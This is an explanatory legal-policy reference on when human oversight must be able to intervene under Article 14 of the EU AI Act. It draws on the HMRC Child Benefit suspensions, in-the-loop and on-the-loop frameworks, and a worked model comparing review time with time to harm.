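# When human oversight of AI must happen: before, during or after a decision, under Article 14 of the EU AI Act

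## Article 14 and the question of when a human must be able to step in

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee "high-risk" AI systems, which are lawful but carry the Act's strictest duties, for as long as the systems are in use. Among other things, the overseers must be able to understand the system, disregard its output and stop it. The article does not specify by when they must be able to do this. A caseworker who confirms every decision before it affects anyone is plainly exercising oversight. Reviewing and correcting a decision a month later is also a kind of oversight, but it is an open question whether it can be effective in the sense of Article 14.

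### A benefit payment stopped by a data match

HMRC, the British tax authority, pays Child Benefit to people who are raising children. In August 2025 it began a first rollout of a new check, which matched its list of claimants against the Home Office's airline data to find people who had been abroad for more than 12 weeks and might no longer qualify. Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, reported in *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* that HMRC had suspended the payments of an initial 23,794 claimants by October, and that over the whole rollout more than 8,000 people who were entitled to their payments lost them without warning.

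The errors arose because HMRC dropped an early check that it had used in a pilot the year before. The check looked for a current record in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which British employers deduct income tax, because such a record suggests that a person still works in the country. HMRC removed the check for the rollout without formally assessing the risk. A lack of experienced staff contributed, according to the Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not 'adequately consider' impact* (2026). Problems surfaced in mid-October, and over the following weeks HMRC brought the check back, restored some payments automatically and let claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone. By April 2026 it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation. Since the scheme's relaunch in March 2026, claimants have had a month to prove their eligibility before HMRC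 suspends payments.

The AI Act does not govern this case, because the United Kingdom is outside the EU and the National Audit Office describes data matching, not AI. But an AI system that flags claimants would lead to the same sequence, so the case helps distinguish output, effect and harm, which are easily confused. The output is what the system produces, here the flag against a claimant's name. The effect is the moment the output changes someone's position, here the suspension of the payment. The harm is the damage that follows, such as the financial strain and distress that some claimants reported.

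A human check could have helped at three points. Before August, a manager who insisted on a risk assessment might have kept the PAYE check in place and so protected thousands of families without reviewing individual files. An official who looked at each flag before the suspension could have caught individual mistakes, but this would have meant reading more than 20,000 files. Someone who tracked the results from the first week might have halted the rollout before October. HMRC's corrections came after the suspensions had taken effect, and for many families probably after the harm as well. They restored money, but too late to pay the rent when it was due.

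Earlier checks also cost money. HMRC put its savings from the rollout at £60 million, and giving honest claimants a month's notice means another month of payments to people who have left the country.

### High-risk systems, providers and deployers

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it is part of or because of how it is used, as the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) explain. The first route applies when the system is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that EU product law requires an outside body to assess. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery. The second route applies to uses in sensitive areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment and education. The overview's examples include software that sorts CVs, scores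 exams or rates loan applicants. Annex III also covers access to essential public services, so an AI system that flagged welfare claimants in a member state could well fall under Article 14.

Putting a human into the process does not take a system out of the high-risk class. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, as the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026) notes, classification depends on the purpose for which the provider intends the system, and a human reviewer does not change that purpose. Some systems with a minor role are exempt, such as those that only carry out a narrow procedural task, but the Commission reads this exemption narrowly, and it is not available for systems that profile people. The law firm Arthur Cox describes human oversight as a condition that a high-risk system has to meet. A company that already has a person involved therefore still has to work out when that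 person must be able to step in and whether their involvement is effective.

The Act divides the work between the provider, generally the organisation that develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it under its own authority. The same organisation can be both. Under the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, a provider may be a public authority that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name, so a welfare agency that commissions its own fraud detection tool could have both sets of duties. A deployer can also become a provider without writing any code. Data Protection Report gives the example of a firm that uses a general-purpose AI tool for a high-risk purpose such as sifting job applications.

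### How Articles 14 and 26 divide the work

Article 14 is mainly about how the provider builds the system. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page has five paragraphs:

- Paragraph 1 requires a design, including suitable interface tools, that lets people oversee the system effectively during the period of use.
- Paragraph 2 gives the aim, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers the intended use and also misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee.
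- Paragraph 3 makes the amount of oversight depend on the risks, on how autonomously the system acts and on the context. The provider can build measures into the system, where that is technically feasible, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.
- Paragraph 4 lists what the overseers must be in a position to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". They should understand what the system can and cannot do and watch for malfunctions, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on what a machine suggests), and interpret the output correctly. They should also be able to decide against using the system in a given situation, to override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.
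- Paragraph 5 adds a special rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance: two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

Under the first two paragraphs on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must take measures to ensure that they use the system according to the provider's instructions, and must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. Paragraph 3 leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources when carrying out the measures the provider has indicated.

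Suppose a company sells an AI system that flags suspicious benefit claims. It could build in a hold, so that payments continue until an official confirms the flag. It could instead let the system suspend payments immediately and instruct the agency to have a caseworker re-examine a sample of suspensions each week. Paragraph 3 describes both types of oversight measure, the first built into the system and the second left to the deployer. The provider chooses between them before any agency buys the system, and that choice largely determines when a human can step in. If the software sends suspensions straight to the payment system, even additional or better-trained caseworkers can review them only after they take effect, unless the agency has the technical means to add its own hold.

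### The four forms of oversight in the 2020 White Paper

The European Commission addressed the timing question more directly in its White Paper on AI of February 2020, a year before it proposed the Act. The White Paper, a consultation document without legal force, outlined duties that a future law might place on high-risk AI. It said that the right type and degree of human oversight could depend on the system's intended use and its possible effects on citizens and companies. It then gave a non-exhaustive list of four forms that oversight could take.

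In one form of oversight, the system may prepare a decision, but the decision takes effect only after a human has reviewed and confirmed it. The Commission gave the example of rejecting an application for social security benefits, which it suggested only a human might be allowed to do.

Another form lets the output take effect immediately, provided that a human can intervene afterwards. In the example given, an AI system may reject a credit card application by itself, but a human must be able to review the decision later.

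The remaining two examples both involve a driverless car. In live monitoring, a human watches the system and can intervene in real time and deactivate it. For example, someone in the car can press a stop button if they judge that it is not driving safely. In the other example, the developer decides on limits at the design stage, long before the journey. The developer programs the car to stop operating when visibility is so low that its sensors may become unreliable, or to keep a certain distance from the vehicle in front in all conditions.

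| Form of oversight | The Commission's example | When the human acts |
|---|---|---|
| Limits imposed at design | Driverless car that stops operating in low visibility | Before the system is in use |
| Validation before effect | Rejection of a social security application | After the output, before the effect |
| Live monitoring and deactivation | Stop button in a driverless car | While the system is running |
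| Immediate effect, later review | Rejection of a credit card application | After the effect |

The Commission's list places human oversight before a rejected social security application takes effect, but after a rejected credit card application does. The two decisions are technically similar, since in both a system assesses an applicant's data and the application is refused. The Commission gave no reason for the difference. A plausible one is that people can usually manage without a credit card while someone reviews the refusal, but often can't manage without social security. By that standard, the Child Benefit suspensions look closer to the social security example, and an official would have had to confirm each one before it took effect.

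The credit card example comes from the White Paper's discussion of applications that the Commission already regarded as high-risk. In 2020, the Commission therefore thought that human review after a decision had taken effect could be adequate oversight for at least some high-risk systems. How much weight this deserves is debatable, because Article 14 describes what overseers must be able to do but does not include the White Paper's four forms of oversight, which set out when they might do it. A lawyer can cite the White Paper as evidence of what the Commission originally had in mind, but not as a rule contained in the Act.

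The White Paper also anticipated the division of duties between provider and deployer. It proposed that each duty should fall on whoever is best placed to address the risk, often the developer during development and the deployer once the system is in use.

### When the duties start to apply

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Most were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but shortly before that date the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use under Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk through a product. The legislators said they delayed the duties because technical standards and guidance were late and the national authorities that will enforce the rules were being set up slowly.

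Many systems will have longer to comply. A system already on the market when the duties begin must comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply regardless, but they have until 2 August 2030. A welfare agency that introduces a flagging system in early 2027 and leaves its design alone could therefore run it for more than three years before Article 14 applies.

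The Omnibus did not change the wording of the two oversight provisions, Articles 14 and 26. Its amendments skip from Article 11 to Article 17 and from Article 25 to Article 27. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which marks every amended passage, shows no amendments in Article 14. The Omnibus did soften the Act's general duty on AI literacy, so employers no longer have to ensure that their staff reach a sufficient level. Article 26 still separately requires overseers to be competent and trained.

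The rules are changing for some products, though. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where sectoral product law already protects people at least as well as the Act does, and for those products it may limit how far several of the Act's requirements apply, including Article 14. Machinery is no longer directly subject to the Act's requirements. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

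### Two readings of effective oversight

On the pre-harm reading, oversight under Article 14 is effective only if a human can intervene before harm occurs. Later review may still be useful, but it cannot replace an earlier chance to intervene.

On the lifecycle reading, a proportionate mix of measures can satisfy Article 14, and that mix can include review and correction after an output has taken effect. The measures as a whole must prevent or minimise the risks, but this reading does not require that a human could have stopped each particular output.

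Neither name is official, and a regulator can hold views that fit partly with both. One example is the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. In its paper on human oversight of automated decisions, the EDPS (2025) accepted that oversight can take place at different stages of a system's life, including before deployment, which is close to the lifecycle reading. It also described real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential, because an operator can still intervene before the output takes effect. The pre-harm reading rests on the same intuition, but the EDPS's description does not imply that the law requires oversight at that stage.

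Official guidance may narrow the disagreement. The Omnibus provides for Commission guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 14 and 26, and the May 2026 draft guidelines on classification describe this guidance as still to come. It will not be binding, and the Commission notes that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

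An agency in HMRC's position would face different questions under the two readings. Since March 2026 claimants have had a month's notice, which gives an official time to act before a family loses any money. This could meet the pre-harm standard if someone examines the evidence claimants send in. The repairs of October and November 2025 could count only under the lifecycle reading, and the agency would still have to explain why a few weeks without the payment was an acceptable risk for families who had done nothing wrong.

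## Human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command

Lawyers and researchers often use three labels to explain what Article 14 requires, though the article itself uses none of them: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. These labels do not reliably show when oversight happens. A provider that promises "a human in the loop" may mean an official who approves every decision before it affects anyone, or one who could look into a decision if she had a reason to.

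### The 2019 definitions

The EU's own definitions come from the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, a panel that the Commission set up and that presented its guidelines in April 2019. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) name the three approaches as ways to achieve proper oversight. The group defined them roughly as follows:

- Human-in-the-loop means that a human can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. The group added that in many cases this is neither possible nor desirable.
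- Human-on-the-loop means that a human can intervene during the design cycle and monitors the system in operation.
- Human-in-command means that a human can oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its wider economic, social, legal and ethical impact, and can decide when and how to use it. This can include deciding not to use it in a particular situation, setting how much discretion people keep while it runs, or making sure that someone can override its decisions.

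The guidelines are not binding. However, Krzysztof Wojdyło of the law firm Wardyński & Partners points out in *Human oversight of AI systems* (In Principle) that the Act refers to them in its recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles.

The remark about every decision cycle supports the lifecycle reading. If even the ability to intervene each time is often impossible to provide, a law that required it everywhere would rule out many systems. The group did not give its reasons, but speed and volume are the obvious ones. A driverless car has to brake before a passenger could approve it, and a benefits agency may flag more claims than its officials can read. The remark carries less weight for high-risk systems, though, because the group was writing about AI in general, and a rule that is sensible for spam filters may be a bad one for welfare payments.

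The definitions also overlap, because each describes a different kind of thing. Human-in-the-loop is about the human's position in the process, human-on-the-loop is about two points in time that may be years apart, and human-in-command is mostly about authority. For example, a caseworker who watches a list of flagged benefit claims and can cancel any suspension is in the loop, because she can intervene in every decision cycle. She is also on the loop, because she monitors the system in operation. And since she can override its decisions, she has at least part of what the group meant by being in command.

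Other writers define these terms differently. In the *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, a human is in the loop only if the application cannot complete any task without human operation or confirmation, which is much stricter than requiring that a human be able to intervene. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes humans in the loop as actively integrated into the system's operation, and humans on the loop as supervisors who step in only when necessary. In a military context, Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, use "in the loop" for a user with complete control to start or stop the automation, and "on the loop" for one who controls only its planning. A passenger with a stop button in a driverless car would be in the loop for Cowen and Williams but on the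 loop according to the assessment catalogue. Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute, in *Humans in the loop*, use "in the loop" even more loosely, for any design that builds human oversight, intervention and collaboration into automated decision-making at strategic points.

### A gate or a switch

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose asking what the human's contribution causes rather than where the human is positioned. In practice, this means asking what happens if the person does nothing.

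If nothing comes out of the process without the person, the person is in the loop. Baum and Laux compare this role to a gate. If the process delivers its output anyway, but the person could have prevented or changed it, the person is on the loop and works like a switch. Their definitions are more exact:

- A human is in the loop of a decision process if and only if, without that human's contribution, no run of the process can effectively generate a decision output.
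- A human is on the loop if and only if every default run generates an output, but there is also a possible run in which the human intervenes and prevents, modifies or overrides that output or the process itself. A default run is one in which nobody outside the process intervenes.

The word "effectively" in the first definition covers sign-offs. If a result cannot take effect without a signature, it depends on the person who signs, even though the computer may have finished its calculation long before and signing may have become routine. If no signature is needed, a person who watches and lets every output pass has no effect on those outputs, but her monitoring still serves a purpose because she would have stopped a faulty one.

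Baum and Laux find the same distinction in an older engineering scale. Sheridan and Verplank published ten levels of automation in 1978, ranging from a human who does everything to a computer that ignores the human. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens extended the framework in 2000 by distinguishing four stages of a task: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. At level 5, as quoted in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the computer carries out its suggestion "if the human approves". At level 6, it gives the human "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". On the scale, this is one small step towards more automation, like any other, but Baum and Laux see it as the point where oversight changes from a gate, where the human must approve the action, to a switch, where the human can stop it.

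Levels 5 and 6 can look identical to a caseworker. Suppose that at level 5 a benefit system proposes a suspension and waits for her approval, while at level 6 it suspends the payment after 48 hours unless she objects. On a normal day she reads the same file and presses a button either way. If she is ill for a week and nobody covers for her, the files pile up at level 5 and the payments continue, but at level 6 every flagged family loses its payment, including those flagged by mistake.

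Approval is the safer arrangement only when acting does more damage than waiting, and a provider has to know which does more before it chooses a default. If the system grants benefits instead of stopping them, a week of unread files leaves eligible people with nothing for that week.

*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* also objects that the scale puts automation and human control at opposite ends of one line. The paper argues that a design can and should have a lot of both. This is compatible with Baum and Laux's point, since a fully automated process can still have an effective off switch.

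Whether someone is in or on the loop also depends on the decision. Baum and Laux use the example of a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route around traffic unless the driver overrides it, and performs emergency braking by itself. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route. Emergency braking happens too fast for the driver to correct, but the driver may be able to adjust its sensitivity in advance. A manufacturer that describes the whole car as having "a human in the loop" is therefore right only about the lane changes.

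### Three modes of acting from outside

Baum and Laux divide on-the-loop control by when the human acts. In the synchronous mode, someone monitors the system as it runs and can intervene immediately. In the asynchronous mode, someone reviews its operation periodically, for example through daily logs or weekly audits, and adjusts its settings or has it retrained to change its future behaviour. In the anticipatory mode, someone sets limits on the system's behaviour, such as brake sensitivity, before it operates.

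Baum and Laux distinguish human-in-the-loop from human-on-the-loop oversight by whether the human can step in before the output takes effect, not by how much time passes. If an agency's system flags claims on Monday and the suspensions go out on Friday, an official who reviews the flags on Thursday can still stop each suspension. Baum and Laux call this "synchronous with latency". If a bank's system freezes an account within a second, an official who looks at the case a minute later is too late to prevent the freeze.

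However, their example of synchronous with latency is awkward. They describe decisions that are "released only after batch review". If nothing can leave the batch until a human has reviewed it, the review is a gate by their first definition, and the reviewer is in the loop. The example works only if the batch goes out at a fixed time unless someone objects. So even with careful definitions, one has to ask what happens to the batch if nobody reviews it.

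The three modes also have no obvious place for reversing a single decision that has already taken effect. Reviewers often do this, as HMRC did when it restored payments, but the asynchronous reviewer Baum and Laux describe changes future decisions. Treating the reversal as a new decision leaves out the weeks in which the family had no money. The gap matters for Article 14 because paragraph 4 expressly lists reversing an output among the things overseers must be able to do.

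Legal writing also uses similar words for different moments. Wojdyło, in the In Principle article, also divides on-the-loop oversight into three variants. By "ex ante" he means a check before the effects occur, even if the system has already produced its output, whereas others use the term for control before there is any output. By "real-time" he means that a person becomes aware of what the system is doing just as the output turns into action, too late to prevent it, whereas a synchronous overseer in Baum and Laux's sense could still do so. "Real-time oversight" in a contract could therefore mean that someone can stop the decision or that no one can.

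### Is oversight under Article 14 always on the loop?

Baum and Laux also make the stronger claim that human oversight is by definition a form of on-the-loop control. They define a human overseer as someone systematically prepared and in a position to consciously monitor a process and intervene if necessary, so as to substantially reduce the risks the AI creates. Such a person supervises the process from outside and need not take part in each decision. Someone who has to click "approve" every time is part of the process, and if she approves without thinking, she is not overseeing it. Baum and Laux conclude that Article 14 may protect people better than Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Article 22 bans certain decisions "based solely on automated processing", a rule that a token human could seem to satisfy.

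Approval alone does not amount to oversight, but this does not show that an approver cannot be an overseer. A guard who sleeps next to a stop button does not oversee anything either, yet stop buttons can still be part of oversight. In both cases, oversight depends on whether the person pays attention, understands the system and has the power to say no.

The text of Article 14 also counts against the claim. The two-person rule for remote biometric identification in paragraph 5 is a gate, because the deployer cannot act until two people have confirmed the identification. Yet in the European Commission's text of the article, the oversight measures ("the measures referred to in paragraph 3") must ensure that this confirmation happens. Recital 73, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls the rule "an enhanced human oversight requirement". Paragraph 4 warns of automation bias "in particular"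 where a system provides information or recommendations for decisions that humans take, so the legislators evidently had in mind overseers who receive a recommendation and decide what to do with it.

Baum and Laux could reply that whether the two verifiers are in the loop depends on where the process ends. If the process is the search for a match, it produces its output without the verifiers, who then correct it from outside. Their approval is needed only for what the police or the company does next. This is consistent with the car example, but the same reasoning places any approver outside the process that produced the recommendation. The claim that oversight is always on the loop then becomes true only because of where the boundary is drawn. Baum and Laux also say that they do not set out to interpret the Act's own terms. Their claim is best read as advice on how to organise oversight.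 It is useful for that purpose, but too narrow as a description of what Article 14 counts as oversight.

### When the approver is also the overseer

Many deployers will have only one person to assign. In a small company, the recruiter who accepts or rejects each of the system's suggestions is likely to also be named its human overseer. The Act seems to allow this. Even under the strict rule for biometric identification, which requires two verifiers, recital 73 allows one of them to be the person who operates or uses the system.

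Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles, but regard it as a design problem. An approver's knowledge of the work helps, but she is partly judging her own decisions and has to get through the day's files, so she may lack the distance to notice that the system is going wrong. She may also miss faults that show up only across hundreds of files, because she looks at them one at a time. An official who read HMRC's flags one by one might never have realised that the PAYE check was gone.

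Long use of a system can make this worse, because people start to think in its terms. Baum and Laux ask whether someone could have reached the same judgment by other means. A judge who sees a defendant's risk score can still weigh the case using her own knowledge of the law and the facts. Their more troubling example is an intensive care doctor who oversees a system that warns of patients in danger. She is on the loop because she can override its priorities at any time. But after enough time with the system, she thinks about risk in its terms, even when she disagrees with a particular alert. Moving the human from in the loop to on the loop does not address this problem.

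Baum and Laux suggest two remedies. One is to have someone independent of the daily work review overall patterns or compliance with the rules. The other is to have the system flag where the approver's judgment differs from an independent benchmark, so that she stops and thinks. They concede that neither removes the tension entirely.

### Real-time, systemic and compliance oversight

The first remedy is the basis of a broader framework. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. "Deliberate" means that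 an organisation has to assign the job and train people for it, so a colleague who happens to notice an error doesn't count. Baum and Laux are among the preprint's many authors, so the two papers are not independent.

The framework separates the task from its oversight. In one of its examples, the task is to diagnose a head scan. An AI tool marks possible bleeding, and a radiologist makes the diagnosis. Oversight comes from a senior radiologist, who audits the diagnoses, and a safety officer, who watches for a gradual loss of accuracy. One person can have more than one of these roles. For example, a radiologist who corrects the tool's mistake while using it is both doing the task and overseeing it.

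Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. In the real-time layer, people stop, change or override individual outputs before they cause harm or break rules. In the systemic layer, people look for problems across many cases and fix the system, the task or the organisation to prevent future harm. In the compliance layer, people enforce legal and contractual duties, as when a hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to order that a model be retrained. In the Child Benefit case, checking each flag before the suspension would have belonged to the real-time layer, tracking the early results to the systemic layer, and insisting on a risk assessment to the compliance layer.

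Both readings of Article 14 can draw on the framework from Gaube and colleagues. They state that oversight can extend beyond real-time interventions to days or weeks, which suits the lifecycle reading. But they add these slower layers to real-time oversight rather than replacing it, so a provider could not cite the framework to justify weekly audits alone. Their real-time layer ends when harm occurs, whereas Baum and Laux's synchronous mode ends when the output takes effect. An official who restores a payment two days after its suspension, and a week before the recipient's rent is due, has missed Baum and Laux's deadline but may have acted before any harm occurred.

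There is little evidence yet on how well layered oversight works. Gaube and colleagues applied their template to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics, which tested whether the template was practical but not whether layered oversight reduces harm. In the hiring case, having two people formally in charge created a risk that neither would feel responsible, so more overseers are not always better.

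### How the models fit Article 14

Wojdyło reads paragraph 5 as the only part of Article 14 that expressly requires a human in the loop. He thinks a human on the loop is enough for the power to stop the system under paragraph 4(e), and he does not rule out that human-in-command might be enough if the aim is only to correct the system for the future.

He is stricter about paragraph 4(d), the power to disregard or reverse an output. He considers human-in-command insufficient there, at least for irreversible outputs, because he takes it to mean controlling the system's overall results, such as whether its pay rises meet a set level of parity, without reviewing individual decisions. The 2019 definition is wider and also covers the decision not to use a system in a particular situation, which is very close to the wording of paragraph 4(d). How much human-in-command can achieve under that paragraph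 therefore depends on which definition one uses.

The table combines his reading with Baum and Laux's distinctions to show which parts of Article 14 each model can help to meet. No model meets all of them alone.

| Model | If the human does nothing | Where it fits in Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | The output has no effect | Required by paragraph 5; can also serve 4(d), since an approver can disregard an output |
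| Human-on-the-loop, synchronous | The output takes effect | 4(a) on monitoring, 4(d) on overriding outputs, 4(e) on stopping the system |
| Human-on-the-loop, asynchronous | The fault carries over into later decisions | 4(a) on detecting anomalies; 4(e), if stopping the system for the future is enough |
| Human-on-the-loop, anticipatory | The system runs within whatever limits it already has | Paragraph 3, as limits that the provider builds in or the deployer sets |
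| Human-in-command | The system stays in use | 4(d) on deciding not to use the system, under the 2019 definition; possibly 4(e) |

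## Comparing the time a review takes with the time until harm

An agency choosing between a check before suspension and a review afterwards needs to know how soon the effect and the harm will follow the output, and whether its staff can act before either occurs. The simple model below compares these times. It is this reference's own illustration and does not come from the Act or official guidance.

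### Three lengths of time

The model counts three lengths of time from the moment the system produces its output:

- R is the time people need to detect an error, decide what to do and correct it. It includes any time a file spends in a queue before someone opens it.
- W1 is the time until the output takes effect.
- W2 is the time until irreversible harm, which no later correction can undo.

If R is shorter than W1, the review prevents the effect. If R falls between W1 and W2, the review cuts the effect short, but the person has already lost something. If R is longer than W2, the agency can only compensate the person and improve future outputs.

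Engineers make similar comparisons. According to *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024), ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, requires the time to detect a fault and reach a safe state to be shorter than the time from the fault to the hazardous event. An analysis published by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, compared the time an operator needs to start certain safety systems by hand with the latest time at which the operator could do so and still meet the safety criteria. Engineers can calculate such deadlines from the physics of the machine, but a welfare agency has to estimate W2 for households whose savings and rent dates it may not know.

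W1 is easier to control. In a California case reproduced in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025), a county told a man on 30 June 2020 that his food benefits would end on 31 July, so he had a month to object. *AllotNet* (2026), a proposal for allocating humanitarian aid, is stricter. It allows the system to queue cases for human review but not to reject anyone by itself. W1 has no fixed length under this rule, because no rejection takes effect until a person acts.

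The AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, also focuses on W1. According to its *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, the procedure must let a person intervene before the organisation applies the decision to the individual. In the model's terms, R must be shorter than W1. This view concerns what human intervention requires and does not settle what Article 14 means.

### Detection as a separate factor

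A review can happen early enough and still prevent very little harm if the reviewer misses most of the errors. Suppose a system makes wrong decisions about 200 people. If a check catches 10% of the errors before the decisions take effect, it protects 20 people from any loss. A review after the decisions take effect but before the harm becomes irreversible might catch 90%. It would protect 180 people from irreversible harm, though all of them would lose something first.

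Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a signal detection task. Overseers need to have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly, and a failure at any step can leave an error uncorrected. If the information arrives late, they also have less time to act.

Reviewers can catch more errors when they have more time to check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this on an AI model that reviewed drafts of company financial figures containing planted errors. The model caught no errors without looking anything up, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The experiment used a single AI model, so it is weak evidence about human officials, but it illustrates how a more thorough check catches more errors but also lengthens R.

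Better tools may ease this tension. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people using an AI assistant were 6% more accurate on average than people without it and spent over 25% less time on each requirement they checked. An organisation therefore has to measure speed and accuracy separately. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes error detection rates and operators' average reaction times. It also suggests planting anomalies, where this is safe, and recording how accurately and quickly operators respond.

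Some errors remain hidden however long a reviewer looks. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated checks that US states could make before paying food benefits. In one version, AI flags discrepancies in the case file and staff check them. The AI can't flag income from a job the applicant never disclosed, because the documents contain no trace of it. In the Massachusetts simulation, this version reduced errors only modestly before staff ran out of flags to check, and more staff time after that made no difference.

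### An example with 10,000 benefit suspensions

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an AI system assesses whether people are still eligible for a benefit and proposes 10,000 suspensions in one batch. Such a system would be high-risk under Annex III, so Article 14 would apply. The system is wrong in 2% of cases, so 200 of the households should keep their payments. A household that goes 21 days without the payment suffers an irreversible loss, such as eviction.

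In one arrangement, the agency holds all suspensions for five days while officials review them and catch 60% of the errors. The 120 households whose errors they catch never miss a payment. The other 80 lose their payments on day 5 and, unless someone finds the mistake later, suffer the irreversible loss on day 26. The hold therefore postpones both W1 and W2. But it also gives each of the 9,800 households that no longer qualify five more days of payments. At €10 a day, these 49,000 extra days cost €490,000, or about €4,100 for each household that the review protects.

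If the agency instead suspends payments immediately and does the same review on day 30, officials catch the same 120 errors, but nine days too late. The households get their money back after they have suffered the irreversible loss. The correct suspensions take effect without delay.

Relying on complaints helps even fewer people. If 15% of the 200 wronged households complain, only 30 have their cases reviewed. Even if the agency decides every complaint in their favour on day 60, those 30 get their payments back too late, and the other 170 never get them back.

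A complaint rate of 15% is not unusually low. In Medicare Advantage, the private plans within the US Medicare programme, patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of refusals to authorise care in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. Insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals that were appealed. The comparison is rough, because the 11.5% is a share of all refusals, including correct ones, and people may be more likely to challenge wrong ones. But the high success rate suggests that many people who did not appeal could also have won.

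The table shows what happens to the 200 wronged households under each arrangement. It also includes a review on day 14.

| Arrangement | Avoid any loss | Restored before irreversible loss | Restored too late | Never restored | Delay to correct suspensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-day hold with review | 120 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 49,000 days |
| Review on day 14 | 0 | 120 | 0 | 80 | None |
| Review on day 30 | 0 | 0 | 120 | 80 | None |
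| Complaints decided on day 60 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 170 | None |

### What an earlier review changes

Moving the later review from day 30 to day 14 spares 120 households the irreversible loss, although officials catch the same number of errors. Each of these households goes two weeks without the payment and gets it back a week before the deadline.

The review on day 14 saves as many households from irreversible loss as the five-day hold does, without delaying correct suspensions. For its €490,000, the agency spares 120 households two weeks without the benefit. The payments they would miss total only €16,800, but that sum is a poor measure of the hardship of having no money for food.

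The review on day 14 meets the pre-harm reading of Article 14 if only the irreversible loss counts as harm. If two weeks without money is already harm, only the hold lets officials intervene in time. The lifecycle reading could allow either the hold or the day 14 review, but the agency would still have to show that its measures as a whole minimise the risk. That is hard to show for a review on day 30 when one on day 14 is feasible.

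The later review also leaves less room for error. Suppose a quarter of the households have no savings and suffer the irreversible loss after 10 days instead of 21. The review on day 14 comes too late for about 30 of the 120, but the hold still protects all of them. R also varies, because some files take longer to review than others. The NRC has funded work on estimating the probability that an operator needs more time than is available. An agency could estimate in the same way how many of its cases would miss the deadline, instead of relying on averages.

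A five-day hold is also useful only if officials can finish the review in five days. Chohlas-Wood cites a US state where experienced caseworkers took under 5 minutes per case to check income alone, and about 7.5 minutes for a broader check. At 5 minutes each, 10,000 files take about 830 hours, which is a full working week for 24 people. The broader check would need 36 people. With only ten people, even the quicker check would take 12 working days, so the agency would have to extend the hold or let some suspensions take effect without review.

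Instead, the agency could hold only the most doubtful cases. Chohlas-Wood's simulation uses risk scores to decide which files staff should check first. If the agency could pick out 2,000 suspensions containing 150 of the 200 errors, a review with the same 60% detection rate would protect 90 households. The hold would delay 1,850 correct suspensions and cost 9,250 days of payments instead of 49,000. But 30 fewer households would avoid any loss than if the agency held every suspension, so it would still need a later review for the rest.

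It could also combine the full hold with a second review on day 14. If that review caught 60% of the remaining 80 errors, it would restore payments to 48 households after a nine-day gap and leave 32 errors undetected. The 60% rate is optimistic, because the second group of officials may overlook the same errors for the same reasons.

### Accumulated harm, unnoticed harm and harmful delay

The model treats each output separately, but some harm accumulates across many small ones. Suppose a system underpays 10,000 households by €3 a week. No single payment causes an irreversible loss, and an official who looks at one file may think the difference is trivial. After a year, the households have together lost €1.56 million. A review of many past payments may be the first real chance to notice the problem. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that this kind of oversight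 scales well but catches individual harm late.

There may also be no single wrong output to correct. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) discusses Holmes v. Knodell, a US lawsuit over a food benefits system that left people facing long waits and unable to reach staff. The paper attributes these problems to the automated system as a whole, not to one incorrect rule. An official who checked individual decisions for errors could easily miss such problems.

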